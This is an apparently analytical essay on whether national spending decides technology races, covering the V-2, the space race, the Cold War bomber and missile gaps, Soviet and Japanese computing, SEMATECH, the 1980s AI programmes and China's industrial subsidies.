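Germany's rocket programme cost about 250 times as much as its atomic research. The programme produced the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, a weapon that climbs under power and then falls freely onto its target. When the V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, no other country had anything close to it in range or speed.

From September 1944 Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp. Nothing could shoot them down, but each carried only about a tonne of explosive and often missed its target by several kilometres. The campaign delivered roughly as much explosive as one or two of the largest Allied bombing raids. The attacks killed about 5,000 people, and probably twice as many prisoners died in the factories and camps that built the missiles. Germany led in missile speed and range, but the V-2 did not change the course of the war because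 it was too inaccurate and Germany had too few.

The war's winners gained more from the V-2 than Germany did. The United States recruited Wernher von Braun, the programme's technical leader, along with many of his engineers. The Soviet Union took missiles, equipment and 400 German scientists and technicians, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents. German spending thus gave both later rivals a start in missiles.

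### Soviet firsts in space

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on October 4, 1957, and put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit in April 1961. *The Other Competitor in the Race* lists other Soviet firsts: two crewed spacecraft in orbit at once in August 1962, a woman in space in June 1963, a three-man crew in October 1964 and a spacewalk in March 1965.

The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, but total spending was a poor guide to spending on large rockets. The Soviet Union had worked steadily on long-range missiles since the end of the Second World War, while the American air force cancelled its main long-range missile project in 1947 and gave the next one, Atlas, top priority only in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union may therefore have put more work into this technology by 1957.

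The Soviet Union's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which American analysts called the SS-6, was unusually large because engineers had designed it to carry a heavy early nuclear warhead. It therefore had more than enough power to launch a satellite. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, compared with 14 for the first American satellite. The missile budget had already paid for the rocket, so the launch cost little extra.

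These Soviet leads were short. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik, put an astronaut into orbit ten months after Gagarin, and carried out a spacewalk eleven weeks after the first Soviet one. Each Soviet first drew great publicity, but even the ten-month lag was small for a technology that takes a decade to develop.

### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a crewed American Moon landing by 1970. Von Braun had advised the government a few weeks earlier that the United States could win this contest because it required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Neither side had such a rocket, so the Soviet head start counted for little. It would have mattered much more for a goal that the existing Soviet rocket could reach.

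Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, used NASA's budget documents to calculate that Apollo cost $25.8 billion, with $20.6 billion spent on development and flights and $5.2 billion on buildings, tracking and overheads. Including the robotic probes and Gemini flights that prepared the way brings the total to $28.0 billion. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) gives the cost of Apollo up to the first landing as about $290 billion in 2025 prices.

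The Soviet Union did not respond at first. Siddiqi (2004) finds that neither the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, nor the leaders of the defence industry recognised how serious the American commitment was, partly because they were still enjoying their lead. Attitudes changed by 1963, when news reports showed that NASA meant to go ahead. Korolev presented a lunar plan to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that June. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Khrushchev became less enthusiastic when he heard that it would cost the equivalent of $40 billion, though any conversion from roubles is rough. In March 1964 Khrushchev promised full support, but two months later Korolev complained that none had come.

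The Soviet government formally approved a Moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Korolev predicted in 1964 that the American Saturn V rocket would fly in 1967, and it did. The Soviet counterpart, the N-1, first flew in February 1969, five months before Americans walked on the Moon. All four of its test flights failed, the last in 1972.

Historians disagree about how far money explains the failure. According to Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, participants and journalists have usually blamed a personal quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to an aircraft engine bureau with little experience of rockets. But Siddiqi also reports managerial gridlock, technical limits and economic shortages from the start. One Soviet project aimed to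 fly cosmonauts around the Moon and another to land them, each with its own rocket. Johnson (1995), in *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, gives most weight to the failure to perfect these two rockets, and traces the end of the programme to duplicated work and competition for resources.

Lack of money clearly affected the N-1's development. To save money and time, its engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground, and the first stage failed on every flight. NASA tested the Saturn V's first stage repeatedly before launch. More money would have paid for a test stand, but it would not have settled the quarrel over engines or merged the two projects.

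The Soviet Union could have imposed order on its lunar programme, as it had with the bomb. From 1945 it ran a single atomic project under one powerful official and succeeded in a much poorer economy. In the 1960s its leaders cared more about matching the American missile force than about reaching the Moon. The spending gap between the two lunar programmes therefore partly reflects how much each government wanted to win, as in the Harris and Vickers model.

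The United States, the richer country, won the Moon race because the goal required a new and very expensive machine, it committed itself first, and it had a single agency that could spend the money well. None of these conditions held in 1957, when the Soviet Union already had a rocket that could launch a satellite and the United States was still catching up. The Moon race is strong evidence that money matters at a very large scale, but NASA also started earlier and was better organised, so it is impossible to tell how much of the victory was due to money.

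### The bomber gap

Each superpower also had to guess how far ahead the other was. In the 1950s the United States twice wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was about to overtake it in weapons that could strike American cities.

The first alarm concerned bombers. On July 13, 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers passing the reviewing stand six times. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, cautions that nobody has confirmed that any aircraft flew past twice.

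American air force analysts assumed that they had seen about half of the fleet. They estimated how fast the Moscow factory could build more. They took its floor space from captured German aerial photographs and assumed that it worked two shifts, grew more efficient with practice and would soon have a sister plant. They also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which they calculated would take about 500 bombers, so evidence that pointed to a force of that size seemed right to them.

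In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were larger, propeller-driven bombers. They forecast that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

A group of CIA economists found the first serious flaw in the official estimate of Bison bomber production by reading the numbers on aircraft tails. They saw numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building in batches of five, not the ten the air force had assumed, so output was about half the estimate. Photographs of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, taken by the new U-2 spy plane in July 1956, showed no Bisons.

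The forecasts then fell quickly. In 1957 the agencies expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers in 1960, and a year later they expected 100 to 200, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, who worked on his staff. The agencies eventually counted about 100 Bison and 50 to 60 Bear bombers, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That total was less than a quarter of the number forecast in 1956.

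By then Congress had already given the air force about $900 million more in 1956 than the president had requested, largely for B-52 bombers. The United States eventually built more than 700 of them, while the Soviet Union turned to missiles.

### The missile gap

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test, and it launched Sputnik within six weeks. That November, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Kaplan argues that air force analysts had little evidence for the figure of 500 and had carried it over from the bomber forecast.

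Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

American analysts could detect missile tests by radar and by intercepting radio signals, but they could not see most of the places where missiles might stand ready for launch, so they filled the gap by reasoning about Soviet factories and goals. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), an estimate the intelligence agencies had approved that February, bases its forecast partly on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bases. The air force dissented because it thought Moscow wanted decisive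 superiority and would build more. A later CIA history, also in Bird and Bird, compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

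The forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Arms Control Association gives an even smaller Soviet force, two missiles at the end of 1960. The difference may come from whether the count includes launch pads at the test range.

Some evidence already weighed against the forecasts of Soviet missile deployment. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but had counted only 15 by August. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

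The agencies disagreed about how to treat the lack of identified launch sites. In August 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they gave three forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers, but acknowledged that they could not identify any operational sites. The army argued that the failure to find sites was important evidence and that ignoring it led to overestimates. The air force replied that the missiles were probably in areas no plane had photographed.

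Money affected these judgements. The air force, which would own the missiles that a large Soviet force would justify building, consistently gave the highest estimates. The army and navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. An employee of Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defence policy, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Self-interest does not fully explain the errors, however, because the CIA had no financial interest in missiles and its estimates were also far too high.

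Spy satellites settled the question. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended the flights, but that August an American satellite in the secret CORONA programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. The agencies still disagreed that June about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. The army and navy estimated "a few", most of the others 50 to 100, and the air force at least 120. Later that summer, according to a memorandum in State Department records, analysts conceded that 50 to 100 was probably too high.

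Satellite photographs from June and July showed new launch sites still under construction and nothing at many suspected sites. In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, though the air force still estimated about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Using the photographs, the agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

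The Soviet Union decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6 ICBMs and wait for a better design. The SS-6 was reliable but enormous, and it burned a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. It led by more than a year in testing an ICBM, since the United States did not fly one over its full range until November 1958. But the first American ICBM entered service in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960. The United States had about a dozen by the end of 1960 and about 60 a year later, and was never behind in the number deployed.

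John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, it is a myth that nobody told him the facts until he took office, because the head of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. But the official forecasts were still far too high, so Kennedy could honestly have remained worried after the briefing.

American spending had already risen by the time the estimate of Soviet missiles fell. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and paid for new science education. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15%. The historian Christopher Preble argues that the administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify this expansion, according to the bookseller Readings' summary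 of his book *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*. A crisis over Berlin that summer also prompted much of the second addition.

The buildup continued after the gap had disappeared. By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, newer solid-fuel missiles that could launch within minutes. The American lead came before much of the money, and the fear of being behind had helped to raise the budget, so comparing only budgets and missile counts would make it look as if higher spending had produced the lead. The Soviet Union then built missiles much faster and passed the United States in the number of ICBMs around 1970. Its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given it a reason to do so apart from the American buildup.

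## Rivalries in computers and chips

Only governments bought missiles and Moon rockets, but computers and chips also sold to banks, factories and households, so a leading firm could pay for its next round of research out of sales. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the Soviet Union and Japan challenged the United States in this field. The Soviet Union fell behind despite an enormous research effort. Japan took the lead in memory chips, and its plans for AI alarmed the American and British governments into outspending Japan.

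### Soviet computers

By the 1970s the Soviet Union reported spending more than 3% of its national output on research, compared with a little over 2% in the United States. Total spending may have been close even though the Soviet economy was smaller. A common Western estimate at the time put Soviet output at 55% of American output, though many economists now think that is too high. On that estimate, a research share of 3.5% against 2.25% would put Soviet spending at about 86% of the American level. The Soviet Union also counted more research scientists and engineers than the United States, though its definition was broader. Military work probably took more than half of the Soviet effort.

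Soviet computer designers were capable. The BESM-6, designed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, went into production in 1968 and carried out about a million operations a second. The fastest American machine had reached about three million in 1964. The larger problem was that Soviet factories made few computers, spread across many models, and a program written for one model usually would not run on another.

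IBM had solved that problem in April 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger machine without rewriting software. Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's family and produced the Ryad series (the name means "row").

Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union decided to adopt IBM's System/360 design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to the journal about ten years earlier, which would be within months of IBM's announcement. The official history gives December 1969. Lebedev's institute praised aspects of the System/360 in a 1966 report, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. CIA analysts thought work on some models had begun before 1969, when Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany,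 Hungary and Poland joined the project. The Soviet Union seems to have committed to IBM's design gradually.

Copying could save time and money and give Soviet users a large stock of existing programs. It was also at least partly legal, because patents covered IBM's circuits and not the general plan of the machine. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum says Soviet designers already knew every main feature of that plan except the eight-bit byte, the unit in which the System/360 stored a character. They adopted the byte so that their machines could exchange data with IBM's. Planners may also have hoped that better relations with the West would bring them technical help.

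The time savings were smaller than hoped. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memorandum from the 1970s, put the project at least three years behind schedule. The first Ryad machines appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 and two years after it announced the successor, the System/370. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, describes the series as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and political importance. The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines. Ryad gave Soviet offices and factories computers they would otherwise have lacked, but copying an existing design could not have put the Soviet Union in the lead.

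Some Soviet engineers blamed their country's decline in computing on the decision to copy IBM, which Lebedev opposed. The record of Japanese firms counts against this explanation. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that ran IBM's programs, and by the 1980s their largest machines were as fast as IBM's or faster. They followed IBM's general plan but made better chips, while the Soviet Union's chips were poor.

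Soviet industry made poor chips partly because research institutes and factories worked apart. An institute designed a product and handed it to a factory with different managers, who earned bonuses for meeting the year's output plan. Stopping a production line to introduce a new product put the bonus at risk. This separation badly hurts chipmaking because a manufacturer improves by processing thousands of wafers, finding the step that ruins most of the chips and changing it, so designers need constant feedback from the factory.

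The Soviet economy also built excellent missiles, so the separation of institutes from factories cannot be the whole explanation either. The armed forces kept inspectors in the missile plants who could reject bad work, whereas a civilian enterprise generally took the computer that planners allotted to it. The separation did the most harm where buyers could not reject a bad product.

Western export restrictions are the third explanation. From 1950 the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, COCOM. The timing of the restrictions fits this explanation poorly. The allies enforced tight limits in the 1950s, when Soviet computers compared fairly well with Western ones, and relaxed them in the 1970s, when the lag was growing. They tightened them again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The Soviet Union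 also bought a lot of restricted equipment through intermediaries, and in 1983 customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of an advanced American computer bound for the Soviet Union.

The restrictions probably hurt chipmaking more than computer design. A smuggled machine for printing circuits comes without spare parts or the maker's engineers, and a factory needs dozens of different machines that work together. The restrictions made an existing weakness worse. Of the three explanations, the separation of research from production and from demanding customers accounts for the largest share of the lag, because it could have caused one even without an embargo and it helps explain why planners thought copying was their best option.

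### Japan's memory chips

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organised a research project with five rival companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. It aimed to master methods for printing much finer circuits, because the industry expected chips with smaller parts to be cheaper and faster. The project ran until 1980 and cost about 70 billion yen, or some $300 million, of which the government paid about 40%. Engineers from all five firms worked in a joint laboratory, but the companies did most of the research in their own laboratories.

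An average of $75 million a year was a modest sum in this industry. IBM alone was spending more than $1 billion a year on research, though on many products. Yet Japanese firms then won the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. American firms had created this market, but Japanese companies' share of world DRAM sales rose from roughly a quarter in the late 1970s to about three-quarters by 1986. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM in 1970, left the business in 1985.

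The joint project probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Japanese firms had other advantages. Their chips were more reliable. In 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that memory chips from its American suppliers failed several times as often as Japanese ones. By the middle of the decade Japanese chipmakers were also investing more in factories than their American rivals, using cheap loans from friendly banks. Research totals omit most of this spending. American firms also complained that the Japanese were selling below cost, and a 1986 trade agreement set minimum prices and called on Japan to buy more foreign chips.

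The American government also copied the idea of a joint project. In 1987 it and 14 companies created SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, with a budget of about $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid just under half. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to work there for six months to two and a half years. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing and did not design or sell chips. At first it tested equipment itself, and later it mostly paid American suppliers to develop better machines. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of its research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

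### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Total research spending by a consortium's members should rise if the consortium commits them to research that each would rather leave to others because the benefits spread to competitors. Spending should fall if the consortium lets them share work that each had been doing separately. Only the first effect gives a government a reason to subsidise the consortium, because firms that save money by sharing work have good reason to do so without help.

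In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow tested which effect was larger, using accounts from 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Six of the companies had belonged to SEMATECH. Other members, such as IBM, are missing because chips were not their main business. After 1988, research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among members and from 7.4% to 11.3% among other firms. Some of the increase among other firms came from new companies entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow compared each firm with its own past and adjusted for its age and for conditions in each year.

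They found that membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8% of sales. In 1991 the members in their data sold $20.7 billion of chips, so a reduction of 1.4% of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research budget of all the firms in the sample. This result supports the sharing explanation. If that explanation is right, members got the same research for less money, and measures of American research spending would have shown the saving as a decline in effort.

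The estimate is less certain than the round figure suggests. Firms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have differed from the others in ways the method could not correct for. A chapter in the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and of marginal statistical significance. Irwin and Klenow could only compare members with non-members, so they would have missed any benefit that reached the whole industry. They found that members became more profitable than other firms, but the productivity figures were too erratic to show whether SEMATECH had any effect.

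Companies disagreed about SEMATECH's value. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed that better factory yields had saved it $200–300 million. Three other members had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium had turned from chipmaking methods to grants for equipment suppliers. Some of those grants failed. SEMATECH supported GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits, but GCA closed in 1993 after losing its customers to Nikon and Canon of Japan.

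### Why the United States recovered

American companies regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. Irwin and Klenow warn against giving SEMATECH the credit, because the dollar had fallen sharply, the trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, had become more important relative to memory. American firms had never lost their lead in microprocessors.

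Memory chips from different makers were interchangeable, so buyers compared price and reliability, which favoured the makers with the best factories. A microprocessor was much harder to replace. IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and within a few years other companies had written thousands of programs that ran only on processors of Intel's design. Makers of personal computers had to buy those processors or do without the programs. In 1985 Intel also stopped licensing its newest processors to most other manufacturers. Its profits paid for the next design and for better factories.

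Japanese firms struggled to follow. They excelled at making a known product with fewer defects, and their consumer-electronics divisions mostly wanted memory and simple control chips. They then lost the memory market as well. Samsung of South Korea invested heavily through the downturns, when Japanese firms held back, and became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s.

The United States recovered mainly because demand moved towards microprocessors, where it already led. Japanese spending on memory chips had produced a lead, but that lead lost much of its value within a decade. No one could have predicted from either country's total research spending in 1985 that personal computers would make microprocessors the most profitable chips in the world.

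### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

In October 1981, while Japanese chipmakers were gaining on American firms, Japan invited foreign scientists to Tokyo to hear about its ten-year Fifth Generation project. The project, run by the trade ministry, MITI, aimed to build computers that reasoned from stored knowledge and could eventually converse in ordinary language. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research.

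| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Alvey (Britain) | Strategic Computing (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 54 billion yen ($417 million) over 11 years | £350 million (about $500 million) over 5 years | $1.0 billion over 10 years |
| Goal | Computers that reason from knowledge | A competitive British computer industry | Machine intelligence, first for military use |
| Technical bet | Logic programming on special parallel machines | Joint projects across four fields | Better chips, parallel computers and AI software, developed together |
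| Result | Fast research machines with few buyers | Closer ties between firms and universities | Useful components, but no intelligent machine |

Japan spent the least per year, averaging about $38 million on its project, against roughly $100 million each for Alvey and Strategic Computing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the figure of 54.15 billion yen. Adding the 2.6 billion yen budgeted for two follow-on years gives the total of just under 57 billion in *Fifth Generation Computer*, which also puts the project at under 1% of the Japanese industry's yearly research spending. The three programs' totals cover different things, since Alvey's includes money from industry and DARPA's excludes the computer research it was already funding.

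### How the alarm spread

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, did more than anyone to make Americans worry about the Japanese plan. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and he needed new funding because DARPA had cut its support for AI in the 1970s. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), Feigenbaum praised the project and called for cooperation in an invited speech in Tokyo, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power through computing.

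DARPA officials were already writing their own plan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces it to Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office. In his first proposal, in 1982, Kahn justified the cost by citing competition with Japan, which he believed was planning to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Kahn, DARPA director Robert Cooper and others then visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path.

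DARPA officials used the threat from Japan anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said of his private talks with members of Congress. A senior congressional aide complained that DARPA was taking Japan too lightly and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Congress approved the programme in 1983. Officials had misjudged their rival in the missile gap, but the officials asking for money this time thought Japan was behind and still found the public alarm useful.

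DARPA also had to win over Congress and the armed forces, which changed what it promised. Kahn wanted to fund a broad range of research and see what it made possible. Cooper insisted on products with delivery dates, so the plan committed DARPA to a driverless army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. All three depended on advances in AI that nobody had yet made.

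Britain responded to Japan just as directly. After a British delegation returned from the Tokyo conference, the government set up a committee under John Alvey and accepted most of its proposals. A speaker in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard (1984), the official report of Parliament, said that Japan's launch had "marked a new epoch" in information technology. European Community governments then agreed on a larger programme called ESPRIT, worth $1.5 billion over five years.

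### What each programme achieved

The Japanese researchers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows from them. They also bet that many processors working at once could do this quickly, and that special machines were worth building for it. By the early 1990s they had machines with about a thousand processors, and on several hard problems the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors used. One of their programs proved results that had been open in a branch of algebra.

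But the software ran only on the project's own machines, as Uchida (1994) acknowledges in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*. Meanwhile, ordinary processors became faster and cheaper every year because millions of customers were paying for their development. A MITI-appointed committee praised the academic results but judged them too far from market needs for companies to sell products within a few years. MITI then paid for two more years of work, mostly to rewrite the software for standard computers. The budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993.

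Scientists who evaluated the project judged it more favorably than journalists did. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, described its economic impact so far as "probably close to zero" but considered this the wrong test for basic research and expected large benefits later. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If so, the foreign governments that treated it as an industrial attack had misread it. The New York Times reported that the project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

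One evaluator in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* thought that fixed phases, milestones and hardware plans had handicapped the research. The organisers had tried to avoid this by planning each of three stages only when the previous one ended. This let them revise the details, but by then the project's reputation, staff and machines depended on logic programming.

Alvey funded joint work by companies and universities on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the ways people communicate with machines. A minister told Parliament that the government expected to put £40 million into about 85 software projects alone, or less than £500,000 each (Hansard, 1985). Spreading the money reduced the risk of backing one wrong idea, but these sums were too small to bring a new product to market. The programme did not prevent the foreign takeover of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.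 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation, bought 80% of it in 1990.

Strategic Computing had the most money and the most complicated plan. Under that plan, faster chips would make better computers possible, those computers would run better AI, and the AI would run the military systems. Speech recognition programs met or exceeded their goals, and a logistics planner helped the American army move equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. But programmers could not build an expert system that worked across many subjects, and computer vision remained too poor for the driverless vehicle, which DARPA cancelled. Managers changed often, and by the late 1980s the programme was pursuing computing speed for its own sake.

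Its most famous product was a parallel computer from the start-up Thinking Machines. About 90% of the company's machines went to federal agencies and defence contractors, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

### Where the frontier moved

The United States spent more than Japan and widened its lead in AI during the decade. Roland and Shiman credit much of the advantage to work outside the Strategic Computing programme, including that of chipmakers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry's graphics developers. Britain's Alvey programme spent about as much each year as Strategic Computing, but Britain did not become a leader. The United States also started ahead, which would have been enough to predict the result without budget figures.

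Announced spending was an even poorer guide to which ideas would succeed. All three programmes invested heavily in systems that reasoned with rules written by people. Today's leading AI instead grew out of neural networks, which learn from examples and which researchers revived in the mid-1980s with comparatively little money. The programmes were right that AI would need huge numbers of processors working in parallel, but the chips that made this affordable came decades later from companies selling graphics cards to video game players. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web, another advance the planners missed, with almost no funding while DARPA was spending heavily on AI.

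The public money was still useful. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that the growth of AI as a field depended largely on public investment, most of it from DARPA. That support trained people and kept laboratories open when companies had lost interest. The country benefited from having many researchers who could move to a better idea when one appeared, even though the official plan had backed a worse one.

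### Direction, competition and buyers

Extra money does most for a challenger when the next technical step is already clear. The Soviet computer programme, Japan's chip project and the AI programmes all depended on choosing a technical direction. Japan's chip project succeeded with a modest budget partly because everyone knew that chips needed finer circuits, and the question was who could make them well. Nobody knew in 1981 how to build a machine that reasoned, so the Fifth Generation's money paid for rapid progress along a path that few others followed. Ryad's planners avoided this uncertainty by following IBM, but as a result they never got ahead.

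Competition between firms corrects some wrong choices. The five Japanese chipmakers pooled research for four years but still competed for customers, so a company that fell behind in quality lost sales. When American firms lost the memory market, Intel could leave it and concentrate on microprocessors. The Soviet system lacked this check because planners assigned the work and a factory with a poor product kept its customers. Similarly, Japan's Fifth Generation project had a single research institute and one official approach to machine reasoning.

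How long a lead could last then depended on sales. Japanese memory makers sold to their own electronics divisions and to American computer companies, and Intel sold to nearly every maker of personal computers. Those sales paid for research and factories on a scale that no government programme matched. Sales income is also why a company's research budget can rise after it takes the lead, as in the race models. Thinking Machines depended on one government, and the Fifth Generation's machines had almost no outside customers, so neither had income to replace public money when it ran out.

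These three conditions are easier to recognise afterwards than to use for forecasting. In 1985 Japan's chip industry had a clear direction, fierce competition at home and buyers worldwide, and a careful observer would have expected it to stay ahead. Within eight years, the United States had overtaken Japan to hold the largest share of world chip sales.

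## Where China's industrial spending did and did not reach the frontier

The countries in the chip and computer rivalries differed in almost every way, so it is hard to say which difference decided the results. Comparing industries within China removes several of those differences, because one government backed them all in the same years, through the same banks and universities, and was willing to spend heavily on each. Some of these industries now lead at the frontier, and others are a decade or more behind it.

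*Competing with China's Public R&D Model*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the United States risks ceding leadership in industries such as semiconductors and clean energy as its share of world research spending falls. With the same national research total, China leads in most clean energy equipment but trails badly in the most advanced chips. Industries also differ in ways this comparison doesn't account for. Foreign governments stopped Chinese chipmakers from buying the best equipment, while solar firms could buy what they liked, and a jet engine costs far more to develop than a solar panel.

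### The size of the support

In May 2015, China announced Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country from cheap assembly to advanced manufacturing in ten sectors, including information technology, robots, aircraft, ships, electric cars and power equipment. As part of this push, officials launched 901 government guidance funds, which invest in chosen industries, and hoped to raise $347 billion, according to CSIS's *Is China a Global Leader in Research and Development?* A separate national fund for chips raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $96 billion in all at the 2024 market rate.

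Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, estimated the total for the International Monetary Fund. They used company accounts and land records to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land, and arrived at about 4% of national output a year. For 2023 the figure was 4.4%, nearly half of it in cash, as the free-market Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America* quotes the paper. Estimates range from 1.7% to 5%, according to SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*

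China's output in 2024 was about 135 trillion yuan, so that range of support comes to between 2.3 and 6.7 trillion yuan a year. China's total research and development spending was 3.6 trillion, but that figure leaves out much of the support, which goes to factories, land and sales. The range is wide partly because cheap loans and land don't appear in budgets as spending, so researchers have to infer what firms would have paid without help.

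### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

The sums in this table cover different years and different kinds of support. The figures for electric cars and airliners are estimates by Scott Kennedy of CSIS, and the solar figure comes from the International Energy Agency.

| Industry | Some of the money | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Over $50 billion for new factories, 2011–2022, public and private | Over 80% of world capacity at every stage of production |
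| Batteries | No separate total; much of the help for electric cars also helped batteries | Over three-quarters of world production in 2024 |
| Electric cars | About $231 billion of state support, 2009–2023 | Over 70% of world production in 2024 |
| Airliners | $49–72 billion of state support up to 2020 | About 15 deliveries of the C919 in 2025 |
| Jet engines | 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) of capital for a state firm founded in 2016 | No Chinese jet engine in airline service by the end of 2025 |
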